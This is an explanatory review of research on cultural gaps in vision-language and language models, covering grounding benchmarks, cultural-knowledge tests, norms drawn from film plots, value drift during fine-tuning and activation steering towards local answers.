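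The countries also differ in what the models had to find. According to the dataset's public page, *GlobalRG Grounding*, almost all of the 40 Polish terms are foods, such as bigos and pierogi, while many of the 37 Russian terms are musical instruments or clothes, such as the balalaika and the kokoshnik. The Brazilian terms include samba, which is hard to draw a box around. Most of these terms are local words in plain Latin letters, such as "zurek". Canadian terms are probably more often ordinary English words, which may explain some of Canada's lead.

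The models' mistakes suggest the same. When prompted to find a *bayong*, a type of bag from the Philippines, they often drew the box around a person. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned the word or what a bayong looks like. For the *ogene*, a double bell from Nigeria, some models picked a person's arm, perhaps because the shapes are similar. Prompting for "the bag" and "the bell" as well would have helped, because a model that finds the bag but not the bayong hasn't learned the word, while one that finds neither has trouble with the image.

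Most of the people who chose the images and drew the boxes lived in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or Ireland. They had to belong to the relevant ethnic group and to have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years. So they knew the culture, but many must have been emigrants, who may choose different images from people still living there. Bhatia and colleagues caution that cultures don't follow borders and vary from person to person, and they call their grouping by country a practical starting point.

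Shwartz and her colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to image collections that are mostly Western. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the text used to train the models. The models they tested did better on Western than on East Asian images in every task. Asking in a language closer to the culture could reduce the gap, but it worked much better when the underlying language model had been trained on plenty of text in that language. Such training reduced the gap even when the questions were in English. Adding more images from around the world may therefore not be enough.

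### How newer models do

Few GlobalRG results exist for newer models, partly because Bhatia and colleagues keep the answers to the grounding task private. In June 2025, Shwartz and Bhatia helped organise *Vision Language Models For All*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR that included a GlobalRG competition. The organisers announced the winning teams but not their scores.

Huang and colleagues used GlobalRG but turned its tasks into multiple choice, so their scores aren't comparable with the originals. They fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of computer-generated images of things that look alike but mean different things. For example, CLIP recognizes both Yuelao, the Chinese god of love, and Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch, as elderly deities, but it tends to miss the red thread or the alchemist's furnace that distinguishes them. The new training improved results by up to 5.49%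 on some cultural tests. One weakness is that they relied on another model to select which generated images to keep. It rated the architecture images 4.0 out of 5 on average for cultural accuracy, while human experts rated a sample of them 2.9.

Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the grounding task in *Rice-VL*, with 990 boxes in images from 11 South East Asian countries. They report the average IoU instead of the share of answers with an IoU above 0.5. The two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a successor to QwenVL, averaged 0.49 and 0.47 across the countries, compared with 0.42 for Grounding DINO and 0.40 for KOSMOS-2. A general-purpose model had therefore narrowly overtaken Grounding DINO, the specialist. Pranav and colleagues attribute low scores to countries that are scarce in the training data. That explanation fits their separate question-answering test better than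 the grounding task, where the best version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.55 on tiny Brunei and 0.44 on Vietnam.

Other researchers have built tests that can be run on commercial models. In *World in a Frame* (2025), Kim, Park and colleagues showed ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 23,000 computer-generated images of food. The models had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it. The dish appeared alone, next to another dish, in front of a street or landmark, or with both a second dish and a background. GPT-5 and Gemini did much better than the open models, but the additions misled them too. Accuracy on the country fell by up to 14 points, and backgrounds lowered it more than other dishes did. On average, 15% of the answers switched to the country of the added dish or scene, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. *Vision Language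 Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) reports similar failures when distracting cues such as flags are added, and traces the failures to the models' attention shifting towards those cues.

When dishes were shown alone, models often mistook European and North American dishes for American ones, which fits the group's argument. But they also often mistook African and Asian dishes for Indian or Chinese ones. When a background was added, the wrong answers clustered around countries such as Mexico and Japan. The models therefore seem to fall back on a few well-known countries, but these aren't always Western.

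*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 21,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, using 4,916 images. Rephrasing the questions lowered accuracy. Models were also inconsistent between the text and image versions, so a single score can overstate how reliable a model's knowledge is.

*ValueGround* (2026), which uses pairs of images to test what models know about the values of different countries, shows a clearer Western lead. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.2% and GPT-5.4-mini 66.6%. The average score across models was highest for the United States, at 68.8%, with Germany, Great Britain and Australia within two points. It was lowest for Mexico, at 58.1%, and below 60% for Turkey, India, Brazil and Russia. Several of these models are the small, cheap versions in their families, so stronger ones may do better.

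The lowest scores come from *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in a detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four koi or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. The model labels each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and gets credit only if both labels are right. Random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 25.3% of pairs correctly, and GPT-5.2 labeled 22.7% correctly.

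To find out whether the models misread the images or didn't know the customs, Yerukola and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions. Gemini's score rose to 40.8% and GPT-5.2's to 45.3%. Reading the images was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the models still failed on more than half of the pairs. Some of those failures may be due to the labels, because the line between "meaningful" and "neutral" is vague. Yerukola and colleagues screened for this by keeping only pairs on which at least two of the three annotators from the country agreed. The models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South East Asia, and better on Western Europe and South America. Only 7% of the pairs use real photographs, which were the hardest for the three models examined in detail.

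Yerukola and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 64,000 generated images of customs described in CANDLE. The smaller one, a version of Qwen3-VL, rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, higher than Gemini's score. It gained most in South Asia, South East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, at 15 to 25 points, compared with 8 to 11 points in Europe. GD-COMET had gained almost as much on Western images as on most others, so this result is better evidence that CANDLE can help where models are weakest. Part of the gain probably has nothing to do with culture, because the model improved most at recognising neutral images and may simply have learned when to use that label.

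## From cultural facts to social norms (2024–2026)

Alongside its image tests, the group built tests of what language models know about customs. The largest is CulturalBench (2025), which Shwartz, Bhatia and Sahithya Ravi of UBC built with researchers from several other institutions. Its 1,696 questions cover 45 regions and 17 topics, including food preferences and greetings. People wrote the questions, and five other people checked each one.

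The easy version is multiple choice with four options. In the hard version, a model judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit for a question only if all four judgments are correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time on the easy version and about 6% on the hard one. GPT-4o scored about 27 points lower on the hard version, where it could no longer pick the likeliest of four options. Models had particular trouble with questions that have several right answers. For example, when asked which utensils people in China usually use, they tend to choose only chopsticks, although people there also use spoons.

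People scored 92.4%, and the models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the hard version. Part of this gap probably arose because the question writers used "red-teaming", searching for questions that models get wrong. GPT-4o scored highest overall and beat Mistral's models on Europe and DeepSeek's on China, so a developer's home country mattered less than how good its model was overall.

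Scores from 2026 are easier to find for small open models than for the strongest ones. The open model Qwen3-32B has 44.6% in Wizwand's April 2026 ranking, *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)*. *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions written in many languages, is a better guide to recent commercial models. Its F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7, GPT-5.5 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 52.8, and their makers have all released stronger models since. Social norms were among the harder topics for most models. Progress was uneven, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 17 points higher than Opus 4.6 in Portuguese but 28 points lower in Russian.

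Some researchers object to this style of testing. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) compares it to judging the health of a banyan tree from a handful of leaves. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman go further in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), arguing that culture is something people do together, which changes with the situation, and that a model trained on general statements about a group can learn only stereotypes. Shwartz's group used statements of this kind, from CANDLE, for GD-COMET and GlobalRG. Zhou and colleagues would call much of this research "localization", which means adapting a product to particular users, and would involve those users in designing and evaluating it.

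### Drawing norms from film plots

In the group's next study, *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) responded to earlier research that gave models survey questions, such as how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person. They argue that surveys suit people, whose answers roughly match their behaviour, but that a language model has no consistent character behind its answers. They therefore gave GPT-4o (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4) film plots and asked which social norms the events evoked.

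The study used English Wikipedia plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. For every film, three people from its country wrote three to five rules of thumb, which are norms in the form "It is [judgment] to [action]", such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o wrote five rules with no country mentioned and five more with cultural prompting, which added the words "As someone with a [country] cultural background". Another 56 people then rated the rules from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how specific they were to the country, and said whether each one reinforced a stereotype.

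The 88 writers had to meet the same residence rule as GlobalRG's annotators, and nearly all of those who wrote about China, India and Iran lived in North America. To bring the other culture to mind, Liu and colleagues first showed them five pictures of things like a flag or a festival and asked questions about the pictures. Only seven people rated the Indian rules, while 25 rated the American ones.

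GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, averaging at least 3.8 in every country. The two sets tied for India and Iran. The human rules scored 0.2 points higher for China, and GPT-4o's scored 0.1 points higher for the United States. The paper calls the American difference not significant but gives it a p-value of .003, which would normally count as significant. The regression probably uses China as its reference point, which would explain the mismatch. Its coefficient is 0.25 in favour of people for China and −0.31 for the United States. If the second coefficient measures how far the American gap differs from the Chinese one, the American gap is 0.25 − 0.31 = −0.06, which fits GPT-4o's small lead. The p-value would then show that the gaps in the two countries differ, and the American gap could still be zero.

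The main finding is that GPT-4o's rules were more generic than people's. Average specificity was low throughout, between 1.7 and 2.8, and people's rules scored only 0.17 points higher than GPT-4o's (p = .037). If the regression had the same form as the one for accuracy, that figure is for China alone. The human writers had to give norms that fit established practice in their country. GPT-4o had no such requirement and was prompted to explain the basics as if to a five-year-old, with examples like "It is rude to curse at people". A model that follows those instructions will write generic rules regardless of its cultural knowledge. Cultural prompting made no significant difference, perhaps because names and customs in the plots already indicated the country.

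*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), a second study of stories, found something similar with a different method. Wu and Piper translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. They collected 588 morals from readers and compared them with morals written by models. Human judges preferred the morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini, but the models' morals varied less between languages and drew on fewer values. The readers' morals also varied only slightly between languages. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two readers with different languages scored 0.42, and sharing a language added only 0.011. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because those morals looked AI-written. This could exaggerate the difference between people and models, although they report that the results hold with those morals included.

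### Are the stereotypes hidden?

Raters judged most rules free of stereotypes, but they flagged rules written by people more often than rules written by GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people are relaxed about stereotypes of their own group, GPT-4o knows less about each culture, and its safety training discourages such statements. Raters were more likely to call a rule a stereotype if it was specific (a correlation of 0.46). All five Chinese raters gave "It is important to study hard" full marks for accuracy and also called it a stereotype. A model that avoids everything people might call a stereotype will therefore leave out some things they consider true.

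Liu and colleagues then reversed the task. They showed GPT-4o a rule and asked it to estimate how people would rate its accuracy, either with no country named or for one of the four countries. They ran each prompt 30 times to get a distribution over the ratings 1 to 5, and measured how far the default distribution P was from each country's distribution Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = ½(P + Q)

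This is 0 when the distributions are identical. It is 0.31 (using base-2 logarithms) if one prompt always produces a 5 and the other produces 4 and 5 equally often. The average was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. GPT-4o's default is therefore closest to its own portrayal of Americans. The test compares the model only with itself, so it can't show whether real Americans would agree.

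For the test of stereotypes, they used 338 rules, mostly the quarter that raters in each country had flagged most often. They discuss four of them:

- GPT-4o predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone. The Iranian raters disagreed among themselves.
- It predicted that Indians would strongly agree that marrying within one's religion is commendable. The Indian raters did agree, but they also called the rule a stereotype.
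- It thought Chinese people would most likely disagree that "It is bad to work all of the time". The Chinese raters moderately agreed.
- It gave a neutral rating as the likeliest Chinese answer on whether lying for personal benefit is unethical, and expected stronger disapproval elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training has hidden GPT-4o's stereotypes without removing them. Liu (2025) comes to the same conclusion in a master's thesis finished a few months later, *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o's social norm biases*.

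The examples show that GPT-4o will make crude generalisations about a country when asked for a number. The rest of the conclusion is less secure. The paper doesn't report how often the model's estimates were wrong across the 338 rules, and the researchers added the title's rule about overwork by hand because its opposite is a stereotype. The prompt also asks for a single number for a whole population, so a model that answers 5 in all 30 runs may only be giving the typical answer, while the human distribution shows how individuals differ. To show that safety training had hidden something, the researchers would have needed to run the same test on a model before that training.

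The story-based design only partly addresses the objection about trivia. The model interprets a situation from a film plot, and people from the country judge the result. But the result is still a one-sentence rule about a country, the kind of general statement that Zhou and colleagues distrust. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Western editors may have written some of the plot summaries.

Later work has strengthened the case for using concrete situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and also asked them about situations they had chosen as important in their culture. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Surveys may therefore be a poor guide to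 people as well as to models, which weakens the contrast Liu and colleagues drew between them. Yao and colleagues also found that models imitating a community portrayed its members as too alike, even when cultural prompting brought the answers closer to the community's.

### What English Wikipedia leaves out

If models lack knowledge because they learn mostly from English, English sources should omit facts that other languages record. Samir, Shwartz and others tested this in 2024 with InfoGap, a method that checks whether each fact in one language's Wikipedia article also appears in another language's version. They applied it to 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian and found large differences in which facts each edition included. The Russian edition was also more likely to highlight facts that reflect badly on the person.

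*WikiGap* (2025) turns the method into a reading tool. It adds Chinese, translates facts that the English article lacks and shows them on the English page. The 21 participants in a study had been largely unaware that such gaps existed. Both projects show that readers of English Wikipedia miss some facts recorded in other language editions. They don't show how much a language model misses, because most large models also train on other languages.

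### Pretraining or later training?

Shwartz attributes cultural gaps mainly to pretraining data. The results of *MSQA* support this for factual knowledge, because scores correlated more strongly with how much text about a culture a model had probably seen than with its general skill with languages. ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro, for example, scored 55.7 in Chinese but 27.6 in Japanese. The evidence is only correlational, since companies rarely disclose their training data.

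*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which Shwartz co-wrote, tracked how the values expressed by four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters changed during the two usual stages of later training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour answers that people or another model rated higher. Bhatia's team asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of each stance, and its drift as the change in that probability over a stage of training.

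Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat, so one company's choices can pass into other models through their training examples.

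Bhatia's team reports that preference optimisation usually did little to change values, because the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances, but one of the three methods they tried raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in stance, this stage could change values too.

The study shows that later training can set a model's opinions on political questions. It doesn't compare countries or cover customs such as tipping, and it leaves the effect of pretraining to future work. Nobody in this line of research has yet pretrained two models that differ only in where their text came from, which would directly test Shwartz's claim.

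Some of the bias occurs even when a model has the relevant knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and compared accuracy on an English question that began "I live in [country]" with accuracy on the same question in the local language without that sentence. Most models scored more than 10 points higher when the question named the country. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 37 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 20 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Starting the question with a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the gap.

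Most of these questions offered one American answer and one local answer, so any mistake on them counted as defaulting to the American one. Yet the models did better on questions about the United States when told that the user lived there than when only asked in English, so English alone was apparently not enough to make them answer as Americans.

Naming the country had a cost. The stories that models wrote became more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues got better results by changing the model's internal state. They recorded the activations *h* (the numbers inside the network) at one layer for prompts that produced local answers and for prompts that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

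v = mean(h | local) − mean(h | not local)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations during generation pushed the model towards local answers without making its stories less varied. A vector computed from questions about names also worked on questions about cities, and early results suggest that a single vector works across languages. If so, the language of the prompt would determine which culture the answers move towards.

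*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports an even wider gap between what open models encode and what they output. The study tested 270 figures and other entities from the mythologies of ten cultures. A simple classifier using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified an entity's culture correctly 88% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 25% of the time. The classifier already reached 53% on the model's input layer, before the model had processed the name, so part of the 88% does not depend on that processing.

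Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of defaults in *DiSCo*. They gave six models 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four options, each normal in a different place, so no answer was wrong. When no country was named, the British and American options together got 35% of the choices, after adjusting for how often each appeared. An even split among the 12 cultures would have given them 17%. The Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options got 3% each. Adding a fact about each option to the prompt changed almost nothing, which again suggests that missing knowledge isn't the main problem.

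When the prompt named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the matching option 50% to 66% of the time. This prompt helped well-documented cultures most, so the gap between them and the others grew. Several of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions were in English, so British or American was a reasonable guess when the prompt gave no location. Choosing another culture's option at least a third of the time when the prompt did give the location is harder to justify.
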